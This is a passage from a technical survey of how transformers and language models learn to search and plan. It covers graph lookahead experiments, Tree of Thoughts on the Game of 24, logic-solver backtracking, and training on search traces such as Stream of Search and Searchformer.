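- **Star.** These are path-star graphs in which the number and length of the paths vary.
- **Balanced.** The generator chooses the lookahead first, with every value equally likely. It builds a path of that length to the goal and wrong branches that are at least as long. It then adds a path leading into the start, and further nodes with random edges, so that a model can't find the answer by some simpler rule such as counting edges.

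Six-layer transformers were trained separately on three kinds of graph (naive, star and balanced), with 883 million examples of each kind and up to 41 nodes per graph. The model trained on naive graphs had low accuracy at a lookahead of 5, although its training data included some examples that hard. The model trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs and worse on naive ones. The model trained on balanced graphs was almost perfect on all three kinds.

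A transformer can therefore learn to search within a forward pass if its training data contain enough hard cases and no shortcuts for solving them. Frydenlund attributes the contrast with the path-star failure to the mixture of graph shapes and lengths, which provides the easier sub-problems. Saparov and colleagues' network also differed in letting each token draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones, which makes shuffled edges easier to connect. However, a model trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads up to 12 could handle lookaheads of 13 and 14 but no higher.

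### Merging paths layer by layer

In a transformer, every token has a vector, and each layer updates it with information from other tokens' vectors. Saparov and colleagues propose that their models use these vectors to record which nodes each node can reach, and that each layer merges these records for all nodes at once.

Take a start node S with two branches, S → A → B → C → D → E and S → P → Q → R → T → U, and let E be the goal. The model has to choose between A and P. If every merge is as large as possible, the records develop as follows:

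| After layer | Record at A | Record at B | Record at C | Record at P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | B | C | P |
| 1 | A, B | B, C | C, D | P, Q |
| 2 | A, B, C | B, C, D | C, D, E | P, Q, R |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E | B, C, D, E | C, D, E | P, Q, R, T, U |

The first layer reads single edges. The second copies the record at B, the furthest node in A's record so far, into the record at A, which then includes C. The third copies in the record at C, which by now extends to E. The record at A then contains the goal and the record at P doesn't, so a later layer can output A.

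The reach doubles with each layer because the records of the nodes at the edge grow too. If A's record extends $r$ steps, the node at its edge has a record that extends another $r$ steps, and the merged record covers $2r$. The reach after successive layers is 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A search that expanded only the record at A would gain one step per layer. The same method works in reverse, with each node recording which nodes can reach it.

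To see whether trained models do this, Saparov and colleagues changed the strength of individual connections between tokens and noted which changes affected the answer. They used these results to reconstruct the computation for 2,000 graphs, and found an unbroken series of merges from start to goal in almost all cases, but none in an untrained control network. In one model, nodes on the correct path mostly copied from the node one place earlier in the first two layers, two places earlier in the third and four places earlier in the fourth, which is the doubling pattern running backwards from the goal. A second model showed a mixture of directions.

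The models often merged smaller records than they could have. They had more layers than the training graphs required, so training didn't reward larger merges. This would explain why the model trained on lookaheads up to 12 failed at lookaheads slightly above 14.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that a transformer with $k \geq 3$ layers can look ahead $1+2^{k-3}$ steps while it writes out a depth-first search, which is 33 steps for eight layers. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, show that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can decide whether two nodes are connected in graphs up to $3^L$ steps across. If most of the training graphs are larger than that, the model learns to rely on how many edges a node has. Harder training examples therefore help only up to the depth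 the network can handle.

### Larger graphs and larger models

In practice, the number of layers did not limit the models. Saparov and colleagues trained an eight-layer model on balanced graphs of increasing size, with 14 runs from different random starting points for each size and 236 million examples per run. As the graphs grew, the share of runs that reached 99.5% accuracy on the training data fell to nearly zero.

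The researchers then fixed the graph size at 31 nodes and varied the number of parameters. Larger models were quicker to reach an early plateau, where they had learned something but not the full search, but model size had no visible relation to how long they stayed there. The same thing happened in models whose tokens can draw only on earlier tokens, as in most current language models. Rewriting the edges as sentences in the style of PrOntoQA ("If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus") did not remove the difficulty with larger graphs either.

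Saparov and colleagues infer that making transformers larger will not give them robust search abilities. Their experiment supports this for small models trained from random weights. However, they ran only four training runs per size, and the results differed widely between runs, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from larger size.

### Writing the search out

Writing out intermediate steps should remove the difficulty if it comes from having to fit the whole search into one forward pass. Saparov and colleagues tested two ways of writing these steps.

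In the first task, the model received a graph and the nodes that a depth-first search had visited so far, and had to name the next one. This requires no lookahead, because the model only needs to find an unvisited neighbour of the current node or, at a dead end, go back to an earlier node that still has one. Three layers were enough for every graph size tested, but larger graphs took more training. Larger models learned from fewer examples but needed more computation in total.

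The second test, called selection-inference, divided each step in two. The model first selected a visited node with an unvisited neighbour, then named such a neighbour. The researchers used four layers for this test. Learning again became harder as the graphs grew, and larger models did not help. The models did well at selecting a node but poorly at naming the neighbour, which resembles Frydenlund's finding that following edges in a long shuffled list is hard in itself. In both tests, the model was given a correct history and had to produce only one step, so the results leave out the errors that would build up over a whole search.

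Writing out the search therefore removes the need for more layers as the lookahead grows, but the model still has to learn to read the graph. Theoretical results support the claim about layers. Ma and Sojoudi prove that two layers suffice for a written depth-first search, whereas a single layer would have to be impractically wide on graphs with many edges. They also prove that training can find the two-layer solution with suitably curated training data. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified model. After training on trees one level deep and then two levels deep, the model performs a depth-first search that also works on deeper trees.

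### From small models to large ones

The networks in these experiments are tiny and were trained only on graphs. Saparov and colleagues' six-layer model, for example, had a hidden dimension of 16. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, repeated the path-star test on models ranging from 1.6 million parameters to leading commercial ones. They asked only for the first node, allowed no written reasoning, and trained each model on a single path length. By their lenient standard, a model passed at a given length if it did detectably better than chance for at least one number of paths.

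| Model | Longest paths solved, in steps |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer's limit is consistent with the original path-star result, since the shortest paths that Bachmann and Nagarajan tested had four steps. Scale increased the number of paths that models could handle much more than the length. For example, Qwen2.5-7B perfectly solved graphs with ten three-step paths, which the small transformer could not solve at all. GPT-5.4's figure is a lower bound because nobody outside OpenAI could fine-tune it.

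Large models also have trouble discovering the method, as small ones do. Models that Xu and colleagues trained directly on paths of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, yet the best of those trained on shorter paths could handle eight steps without further training. When they taught models to write out the path backwards from the goal, the models solved 20-step graphs after only 20 training updates. Xu and colleagues call this backwards writing "backtracking", although the model doesn't return from a dead end. It works for the same reason as Bachmann and Nagarajan's reversed paths.

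Training in stages lets a model handle much longer lookaheads than training on one length. After staged training by Huang, Nickell and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B handled lookaheads of up to 256, which is strong evidence that the scaling results of Saparov and colleagues don't reflect a fixed limit of transformers. However, the training transferred poorly to PrOntoQA, which suggests that a model can learn to search one kind of graph without learning to search in general.

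Large models show some ability to plan in ordinary language tasks without writing out their steps. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found internal features in Qwen-3 models that represented an upcoming word, such as "accountant", and made the model write "an" before it instead of "a". This ability grew with model size between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, but even the larger models seldom planned far ahead when writing rhyming couplets.

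Newer models do better at questions that chain several facts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, an online post, reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-fact questions and 34% of three-fact questions without a chain of thought. Another post, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, reports that GPT-6 Astra is much better at such questions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Each fact leads to the next without a choice between branches, so these questions test the depth of hidden reasoning, not search. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of tasks that models can complete without written reasoning, measured by the time a person needs. This length has doubled about half as often as it has for software tasks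 done with written reasoning. Redwood Research attributes most of the gains in capability since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

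## The Game of 24: adding a search tree around the model

When Hao and colleagues ran a tree search on PrOntoQA, a program outside the model decided which partial solutions to extend, and the model only suggested and judged single steps. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method of this kind and tested it mainly on the Game of 24.

The game is a larger version of the puzzle with 2, 3 and 5. A player must make 24 from four numbers with the four arithmetic operations, using each number exactly once. Any two numbers can give six results, because subtraction and division work in either order. That makes 36 possible first moves, 18 second moves and 6 third moves, or 3,888 sequences. An ordinary program can try them all in a fraction of a second, so the game is interesting only as a test of language models.

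### The algorithm

A "thought" in this method is one reasoning step, which in the Game of 24 means one equation and the numbers it leaves over. A state is the problem plus the thoughts so far. The program repeats three operations:

1. **Propose.** For each state it has kept, the program asks the model for a list of possible next steps. The model writes the whole list in one reply, which helps it avoid repeating itself.
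2. **Rate.** The program asks the model whether each new state can still reach 24, and the model answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It may try a few combinations first, or reason that the remaining numbers are too small. The program collects three ratings per state.
3. **Keep.** The program keeps the $b$ states with the highest ratings and discards the rest.

If $S'_t$ is the set of new states in round $t$ and $V$ is the rating, the program keeps

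$$S_t=\arg\max_{S\subset S'_t,\ |S|=b}\ \sum_{s\in S}V(s).$$

After three rounds, the model writes the full equation from the best remaining state. The search is a beam search, so the program never returns to a state it has discarded.

The depth-first version does backtrack when a state's rating drops to a set threshold. The program abandons that branch and returns to the parent state. Yao and colleagues used this version for crosswords, where a solution takes up to ten steps.

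### One game worked through

Suppose the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13, the program keeps two states per round, and the model proposes these four first steps:

| First step | Numbers left | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 + 13 = 23 | 4, 9, 23 | No |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes |

The first option fails because 4 and 9 can't make the 1 needed to turn 23 into 24, though it looks inviting because 23 is so close. A chain of thought that opens with it can't reach 24 unless it backtracks. In the tree search, a good evaluator rates the first two states "impossible" and the other two "sure", and the program keeps {4, 4, 10} and {6, 9, 13}.

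In the second round, the model might propose two steps from {4, 4, 10}. The first, 4 + 4 = 8, leaves {8, 10}, which can't make 24. The second, 10 − 4 = 6, leaves {4, 6}. From {6, 9, 13}, the model might propose 13 − 9 = 4, which also leaves {4, 6}. In the third round, 4 × 6 gives 24, so the answer is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

Both branches arrived at {4, 6}, but a program that stores states as text treats them as different and fills both of its places with them. Detecting such duplicates is easy when the states are sets of numbers but hard when they are paragraphs of prose, and *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) lists it as an open problem.

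### What GPT-4 scored in 2023

Yao and colleagues took 1,362 games from a website that orders them by how long people take to solve them, and tested GPT-4 on games 901 to 1,000, which are fairly hard. They ran the experiments in May 2023, before there were reasoning models.

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| One chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Majority vote over 100 chains | 9% |
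| Direct answer with up to ten revisions, told each time if it is wrong | 27% |
| Best of 100 chains, picked by a perfect checker | 49% |
| Tree search, one state kept | 45% |
| Tree search, five states kept | 74% |

About 60% of the chains of thought could no longer reach 24 after their first equation. When GPT-4 sampled 100 chains per game and a checker picked out any correct one, it solved 49% of the games. If each chain had a 4% chance on every game, at least one of the 100 would have succeeded 98% of the time, so GPT-4's successes must have clustered on certain games.

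Keeping a single state raised the score from 4% to 45%, and keeping five added another 29 points, both without backtracking. The single-state version carries no alternatives from one round to the next, so more than half of the total gain came from comparing options before committing to one.

The crosswords give some evidence on backtracking, although there were only 20. The depth-first search got 60% of the words right and solved four puzzles. Without backtracking, it got 20% of the words right and solved one. Pruning branches helped on average, but GPT-4 sometimes rejected a correct grid because it didn't know a word. For example, it mistook "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a typo. With pruning switched off, the search found solutions to three puzzles it had otherwise missed, though it mostly failed to choose them as its final output.

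The tree search cost $0.74 per game, compared with $0.47 for 100 chains of thought. These prices don't fit the paper's token counts, which are about 5,500 generated tokens for the tree and 6,700 for the 100 chains. At the token prices that the other entries imply, the tree's tokens would have cost about half as much as stated. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) describes a tree search that used 15,300 tokens and solved 81% of games, counting the better of two runs. It presents this as fewer tokens than Tree of Thoughts needs, which suggests that the count of 5,500 was too low.

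Later tree methods solve almost all of the puzzles. *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports success rates of 93.7% for Forest of Thought and 100% for its own method. That method also works backwards from 24, and a program matches the forward and backward halves without calling the model, so its result is partly due to the program.

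### Reasoning models without a tree

Rahman (2025), in *Large Language Models in Numberland*, tested five chatbots on the game without an external search program in the week from 30 December 2024. Their scores ranged from 10% to 73%. The highest score came from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which scored only 27% on 25 harder games.

The same five chatbots scored 74% to 95% on arithmetic and on checking whether numbers are prime, so Rahman concluded that the trial and error held them back. Rahman used different games from Yao and colleagues, so o1's 73% is not comparable with the tree's 74%. However, o1's score does show that by the end of 2024 a model could solve most ordinary games in a single chain of thought. All of these models are now well over a year old, and their scores are no guide to what the models of late 2026 can do.

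### How accurate the evaluator has to be

A tree search can keep the right branches only if its evaluator identifies them. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters for translating questions into database queries and solving school word problems with short Python programs. They used CodeLlama-13B to write the programs and compared tree search with re-ranking, a form of best-of-n that uses the evaluator to score several complete answers and selects the highest-scoring one.

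They first used an artificial evaluator that knew the correct result but inverted its score a chosen share of the time. When the evaluator was 80% accurate or less, tree search did worse than re-ranking, and it did better only at about 90%. Real models were mostly less accurate than that. Given a correct and an incorrect program, GPT-4-Turbo chose the correct one about 76% of the time on the database tasks and 94% of the time on the word problems.

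The researchers then ran the full search with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator and gave it the results of executing each program. On the word problems, tree search scored 51.0% and re-ranking 47.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. Tree search was much slower. On one set of database questions with CodeLlama-13B as the evaluator, it took 296 seconds per question, compared with 17 for re-ranking.

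The evaluator's errors compound with depth in a tree search, because the search needs a good judgement at every level, while re-ranking needs only one, about finished answers. Chen and colleagues also found that once an incorrect partial program received a high score, the search stayed with it and explored little else.

Yao and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite. When GPT-4 proposed the steps and the weaker GPT-3.5 rated them, the tree search solved 64% of games. With the roles reversed, it solved 31%, so a weak proposer reduced performance more than a weak evaluator did. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) likewise found that larger models help by generating better steps, not by judging them better.

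Partial solutions in the Game of 24 are unusually easy to evaluate, which probably explains the difference. After one step only three numbers remain, and a little trial arithmetic often settles whether they can make 24, whereas a half-written database query has no comparable test. *How Far are LLMs from Real Search?* (2025) gives an example that starts from 4, 5, 6 and 10. The model scored {4, 4, 5}, which can be solved as 4 × 5 + 4, at 0.7 and the dead end {5, 10, 10} at 0.1. The tree is also only three levels deep, and because the search keeps five states at each level, a good state can survive a mediocre rating.

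### When the next step is hard to predict

Tree search also helps little on problems where the next step is obvious. Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Empirical Complexity of Reasoning and Planning in LLMs*, examined 50 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. A solver could work through 49 of them by always picking an equation with a single unknown and solving it. Tree search brought little improvement on GSM8K, and majority voting over several chains did better for the same number of tokens. Yao and colleagues had found a similarly small gain from tree search with GPT-4, which solved 90 of 100 such problems with a tree and 86 without.

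Nobody knows a short rule for picking the right first move in the Game of 24. Kang and colleagues point out that a close relative of the game, with any number of inputs and any target, is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. This is only an analogy for the four-number game, which has 3,888 possible sequences of moves, few enough for a computer to check them all. But they don't fit in a three-line chain of thought, so a model writing one has to guess.

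Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,200 solved games to see whether it could learn to guess well. It failed every test game, whether it wrote out the steps or answered directly. They attribute this to a mismatch between short chains and the structure of the problem. But the training examples contained only steps that led to the solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model could learn to search in writing, including the wrong steps.

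A different experiment in the same paper does bear on that. It compared two ways of finding a flight route between two cities, with a program running a breadth-first search or the model writing out the same search in one chain. GPT-3.5 did about as well either way. GPT-4 did worse when it had to write out the search itself, especially without examples. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) had the model write out its own search for the Game of 24, using a prompt that contained worked depth-first searches. One typical error was that the model kept searching after it had found a solution.

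### Tree search over free text

The Game of 24 suits tree search because its steps are few and short. Ordinary reasoning in prose has neither advantage, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model, lists tree search among its unsuccessful attempts. The team tried Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a branch by playing it out to the end and explores further the branches that turn out well. Their plan followed the Go program AlphaGo. A value model, trained to estimate how promising a state is, would guide the search. The answers found would then be used to train both the value model and the reasoning model, and the cycle would repeat.

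One obstacle was the size of the search space. A chess player has a limited number of legal moves, but a language model can continue with any token in its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible ten-token steps. DeepSeek's researchers limited how many continuations the search could add at each point, but it then tended to get stuck on solutions that were only locally good.

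The other obstacle was the value model, which guides every step. The search is limited by how accurately this model scores unfinished reasoning, and the team found the model hard to train. AlphaGo improved because its value model improved with each cycle, but the team could not reproduce this with text. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for formal mathematics, has an advantage here because a proof checker confirms its steps.

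The negative result applies to using tree search to train a model over repeated cycles. DeepSeek's researchers thought that tree search could still help a finished model answer questions if it was paired with a good value model. They also showed that majority voting over parallel samples raised R1's accuracy on competition mathematics from 79.8% to 86.7%.

### Ratings without guarantees

Research on search algorithms has dealt with some of these difficulties for decades. A\*, for example, ranks states by $g+h$, the cost so far plus the estimated remaining cost. If $h$ never overestimates, A\* finds a lowest-cost solution. Sharon translates Tree of Thoughts into these terms and finds that they fit only partly. Most versions assign no cost to the steps, so $g$ is zero. The model's rating estimates the chance of success, not the remaining cost, although taking $-\log$ of a probability gives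 a value that behaves like a cost.

Sharon compared twelve set-ups from nine papers, and none computed $h$ from an explicit model of the problem. When a set-up had an estimate, it came from a trained model, even if a program could check the final answer exactly. Without a computed estimate, the set-ups lose the guarantees that made the classical algorithms attractive.

For the Game of 24, the guarantee of a shortest solution doesn't help because every solution takes three steps. A guarantee that the program never discards a state from which 24 is still reachable would be more useful. Code could provide this by trying all 108 ways to continue from three numbers, but it would then be solving the puzzle without the language model. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) proposes discarding states that contain nothing new, a compromise taken from classical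 planning. It calculates that this could remove 88.2% of the states in an average game. The calculation is based on the game itself, and a model judging novelty may do less well.

The survey also shows that researchers adapt the search to the length of the solution. When solutions are short, as in the Game of 24, they keep several states and compare them at each level. They usually handle longer solutions by following one path to the end before considering another, using either depth-first search or Monte Carlo tree search.

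### Searching over the first word of a step

*Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (Ling, Huang and colleagues, 2026) greatly reduces the search space by searching only over the word that opens each step. Reasoning models often begin a step with "Wait", "So" or "Alternatively", and the choice influences whether they check their work, carry on or try something else. In a preliminary experiment, a larger model wrote only the first token of each step for a smaller one. These tokens made up 2.9% of the text, yet average accuracy rose by 6.2%.

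In the full method, the program pauses generation after each step. It appends each candidate word in turn and reads the model's internal state. One small estimator, trained to imitate a larger model, scores the word's chance of leading to a correct answer. Another predicts how much of the solution would be complete with that word added. The program adds the two scores and draws a word at random, favouring those with higher totals.

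Ling and colleagues tested this on two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 and four sets of questions, with these average changes:

| Model | Accuracy | Length of text |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | +4.0 points | −22.3% |
| 7 billion parameters | +3.5 points | −22.6% |

The method looks one word ahead and then commits, so it is closer to a guided greedy search than to a tree search. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from the limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, since a model that writes less is less likely to reach the limit before it finishes. Even so, the result suggests that small reasoning models often reconsider at the wrong moment, and that better timing can make their answers both shorter and more accurate.

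### Backtracking when a logic solver objects

If the evaluator is the weak point, one remedy is to replace its judgment with a proof. In *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the model writes each reasoning step in three parts: the facts it uses, any background knowledge it assumes, and its conclusion. A model translates these into formal logic. A solver then adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises and looks for a contradiction. If there is one, the conclusion follows.

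The step receives the score

$$\text{SBR}=\lambda R_{\text{fidelity}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{verify}}.$$

The fidelity term is 1 if the premises are consistent and come from the problem or from acceptable common knowledge, and 0 otherwise. The verification term is 1 for a proved step, 0 for a refuted or untranslatable one, and an intermediate value if the solver can't prove or refute the step. When a step's score or the running average falls below a threshold, the program returns to the last accepted step and prompts the model to try again, with an explanation of what went wrong.

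Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight sets of reasoning questions and measured final accuracy, the share of unverified steps, and a combination of the two. LogicTrack improved 133 of the 168 results. GPT-4o-mini gained the most among the commercial models; its average accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%. Its accuracy rose from 54.3% to 79.9% on ProofWriter but fell from 61.9% to 54.6% on LogiQA, a test of logical reading. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems in everyday language, Gemini 2.5 verified far more of its steps, but its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.6%. The changes in accuracy are more informative than the changes in verified steps, because the search selects for verified steps and is almost certain to produce more of them.

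A solver of this kind detects invalid steps but accepts valid ones that don't help reach the conclusion. LogicTrack would therefore have accepted InstructGPT's typical first error on PrOntoQA, which was a valid step in the wrong direction. The remaining weaknesses are in translating the text into logic and determining what counts as common knowledge, both of which still depend on a model.

Hu and colleagues also turned the search histories into about 6,000 training examples. Each contains a step that the solver rejected, a special token that marks the backtrack, and the corrected continuation. A model trained on these examples learns to backtrack in its own chain of thought, without a program or solver to trigger the backtracking.

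## Countdown and mazes: training on searches that include mistakes

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a model on complete searches, including every dead end and backtracking step, whereas each of LogicTrack's training examples showed only one recovery. They used Countdown with four input numbers and a target between 10 and 100.

### A search tree as one line of text

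A program runs an ordinary search and prints a line of text for each thing it does. For the puzzle of making 10 from 2, 3 and 5, a depth-first search in the Stream of Search format could begin like this:

```
Current State: 10:[2, 3, 5], Operations: []
Exploring Operation: 2*5=10, Resulting Numbers: [3, 10]
Generated Node #0,0: 10:[3, 10] Operation: 2*5=10
Moving to Node #0,0
Current State: 10:[3, 10], Operations: ['2*5=10']
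Exploring Operation: 3+10=13, Resulting Numbers: [13]
13,10 unequal: No Solution
```

The number before each bracket is the target. After two more failures, at 7 and 30, the search goes back to the start:

```
Moving to Node #0
Current State: 10:[2, 3, 5], Operations: []
Exploring Operation: 2+3=5, Resulting Numbers: [5, 5]
```

The line "Moving to Node #0" is the backtracking step. The next line restates the earlier state in full, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct it.

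Gandhi and colleagues left the program's estimates of which states look promising out of the text, so that the model would form its own estimates, which later training could improve.

### Learning from twelve imperfect solvers

The searches came from 12 strategies, which combined one depth-first and five breadth-first methods with each of two heuristics for ranking states. The breadth-first methods kept between one and five states per level. One heuristic compared the sum of the remaining numbers with the target, and the other compared it with the target's factors. Because the strategies discarded many states, only 57.1% of the 500,000 searches reached the target.

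Gandhi and colleagues trained a transformer with 250 million parameters from scratch on these searches, and an identical model on only the correct steps for the same problems. On new sets of input numbers, the search-trained model solved 51.27% of problems and the other model solved 25.73%, even though 43% of the searches in the first model's training data had failed.

The search-trained model wrote mostly well-formed searches, with about two arithmetic errors in each. The states it visited overlapped most with those of depth-first search using the sum rule, but the overlap was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it didn't copy any single strategy. It solved slightly fewer problems than the 12 strategies did on average, but those programs never had to do their own arithmetic.

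Fine-tuning only on correct steps may partly explain why Kang and colleagues' Game of 24 model failed every test game.

However, the comparison gives the search-trained model an advantage. Both models trained for the same number of steps, but the search texts were much longer. At test time, the search-trained model could try many combinations in a single answer, while the other could try only one. Some of the gap may come from these extra attempts, which is why later work on Countdown and Sudoku compared backtracking with repeated sampling at equal compute.

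### Improving on the solvers

Gandhi and colleagues then used the model's own searches to improve it. In one method, they trained it on 100,000 correct searches it had generated for training problems, then repeated the process. Three rounds raised its accuracy by about 5 points. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and short searches raised it by about 6 points. With both methods, the model also made fewer arithmetic errors and visited fewer states.

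The improved models solved about 36% of 10,000 training problems that one strategy had failed to solve when the researchers built the dataset, though another of the 12 strategies might have solved them. The models also solved about 4% of 10,000 problems that none of the 12 strategies had solved, which is better evidence that they learned to search in ways that the strategies did not. An exhaustive program would still find a solution to every one of these problems.

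Moon, Park and Song (2024), in *Guided Stream of Search*, found a way to use the correct solutions as well. When they gave a search-trained model the first correct step as a hint, it solved 73% of training problems, and with two correct steps it solved 92%. But a search that opens with a lucky guess is unlike anything the model would write itself, and they worried that training on such text could damage its search ability. They therefore inserted the correct steps into failed searches:

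1. The model searches and fails.
2. A program goes to the last correct state in the search, replaces one of the steps tried there with the correct one, and deletes everything that follows.
3. The model continues from that point. If it fails again, the program inserts the next correct step in the same way.

The edited text reads like a search that tried some bad options before finding a good one. After training on these searches and then with reinforcement learning, the model solved 75% of problems with targets it had seen in training and 73% of those with new targets. Reinforcement learning without the guided searches reached 65% and 66%. Rewarding the model for reaching correct intermediate states added less than a point to those figures. The correct solutions were much more useful as part of a plausible search than as a basis for rewards. However, the method requires a known solution for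 every training problem.

### How models keep track of a long search

A search-trained model has to apply the same operations early and late in a long text. Zhang and colleagues examined this with 54 transformers of 3 to 48 layers, all trained on Stream of Search traces. The way the network represents token order mattered most. Absolute position encoding labels each token with its position in the text, whereas rotary encoding makes the network compare tokens by the distance between them.

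The same small part of a search can appear near the start of one trace and near the end of another, depending on how many dead ends came before it. A network that relies on absolute positions may have to learn that part separately at each position. Rotary encoding did better than absolute encoding in 71 of 81 comparisons. On a mixture of breadth-first and depth-first traces, one large model scored 42.2% with absolute encoding and 54.3% with rotary.

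Zhang and colleagues also shifted all the position numbers by 16 in two trained models. The model with absolute encoding changed about a quarter of its predictions of the next move, and its success rate fell 40 points from 52.7%. The model with rotary encoding changed none of its 94,278 predictions.

Their theory also predicts that a model's number of layers limits the depth of the search tree it can track in one forward pass. Countdown barely tests this, because its trees have at most four levels. In a more relevant experiment, they split tasks with eight levels of nested tool calls into one level per call, which raised the accuracy of eight open models from 1–15% to 43–99%.

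The Countdown experiments provide little evidence about harder problems, since all the training and test sets drew on the same range of problems. Zhang and colleagues closely examined two models, which solved about 80% of problems with three numbers but only 10% to 20% of those with four. A limit of 512 tokens per answer may explain part of this drop. Within that limit, the original solvers also reached the target on fewer than half of the problems.

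### Imitating A\* and then shortening it

In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained models on traces of A\* search. In a maze, A\* always explores the position with the lowest sum of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining. The estimate is the number of steps to the goal if there were no walls.

The trace records each operation in five tokens. For example, "create 0 1 c1 c2" adds the cell at (0, 1) to the list of unexplored cells, where c1 means the cell is one step from the start and c2 means it is an estimated two steps from the goal. A matching "close" entry marks the cell as explored. The finished plan comes after the trace.

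On mazes, small models trained on traces and plans did better than larger models trained on plans alone, even with a tenth of the training examples. When the A\* program broke ties in a fixed way, the models exactly reproduced its output, which ran to thousands of tokens, on more than 90% of test mazes. A 90% chance of producing 3,000 tokens without a mistake requires an error rate below about one in 28,000 tokens, so errors need not build up quickly in a long text if each token is predictable enough.

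The researchers also used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares and a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They broke ties in the search at random, so the model learned to produce different searches for the same puzzle. They then sampled 32 outputs per training puzzle, kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan if it was shorter than the original, and trained the model on these. After three rounds, the model, called Searchformer, wrote traces that were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A\*.

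| Model | Parameters | Sokoban puzzles with an optimal plan |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 45 million | 86.8% |
| A\* traces and plans | 45 million | 90.8% |
| Searchformer | 45 million | 93.7% |
| Plans only | 757 million | 92.2% |

The 93.7% figure is the share of puzzles for which at least one of 64 sampled outputs contained an optimal plan, not the success rate of a single search. With only 200 test puzzles, the difference between Searchformer and the largest plans-only model could be due to chance. It is clearer that training on traces let a small model match one about 17 times its size.

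Both the scoring and the selection of shorter outputs checked only whether the plan was optimal, not whether the trace was a legal search or whether the plan followed from it.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University checked both in *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with about 380 million parameters on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells, each with its A\* trace. A program then replayed every trace the models wrote and rejected any that entered a wall, closed a cell that was not on the open list, or led to a different plan from the one the model gave.

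On mazes without loops, the model found a correct plan 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those plans had a valid trace. On mazes with randomly placed walls, like those Lehnert and colleagues used, the figures were 56.2% and 81.1%. Correct plans had valid traces less often as the searches grew longer. A model trained on traces of up to 3,500 tokens solved 16.2% of mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and barely half of its correct plans had a valid trace.

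In the main experiment, the researchers shuffled the search traces among the training mazes, so each maze kept its correct plan but was paired with the trace from an unrelated maze.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Plans only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Without loops | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Without loops | Cave-like | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Random walls | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
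| Random walls | Cave-like | – | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces wrote no valid traces, but they usually found more correct plans than the models trained on real ones. The advantage on random walls held up when the researchers repeated the training with different random starting weights.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct plans did not reliably make the traces more accurate. On mazes with random walls, the model trained on correct traces went from producing correct plans 56.2% of the time to 89.1%, while the share of those plans with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The model trained on swapped traces reached 98.5% correct plans.

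Searchformer's improvement after training on searches doesn't show that the model finds its plan by searching in the text, since irrelevant traces can raise accuracy from 10% to 83%. Trace length isn't good evidence of this either. On mazes like those in training, longer A\* searches went with longer model traces, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but on random-wall mazes, which that model had never seen, the correlation was 0.02.

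The objection has less force against Stream of Search. In the maze experiments, the plan comes after the trace, so a model can write an irrelevant search and still give the right plan. In Countdown, Gandhi and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if the correct sequence of operations appeared in the search itself, so a search over a different set of numbers would fail. A model could still have worked out the answer in its hidden states and written a few dead ends only because its training data contained them, which their scoring would not detect.

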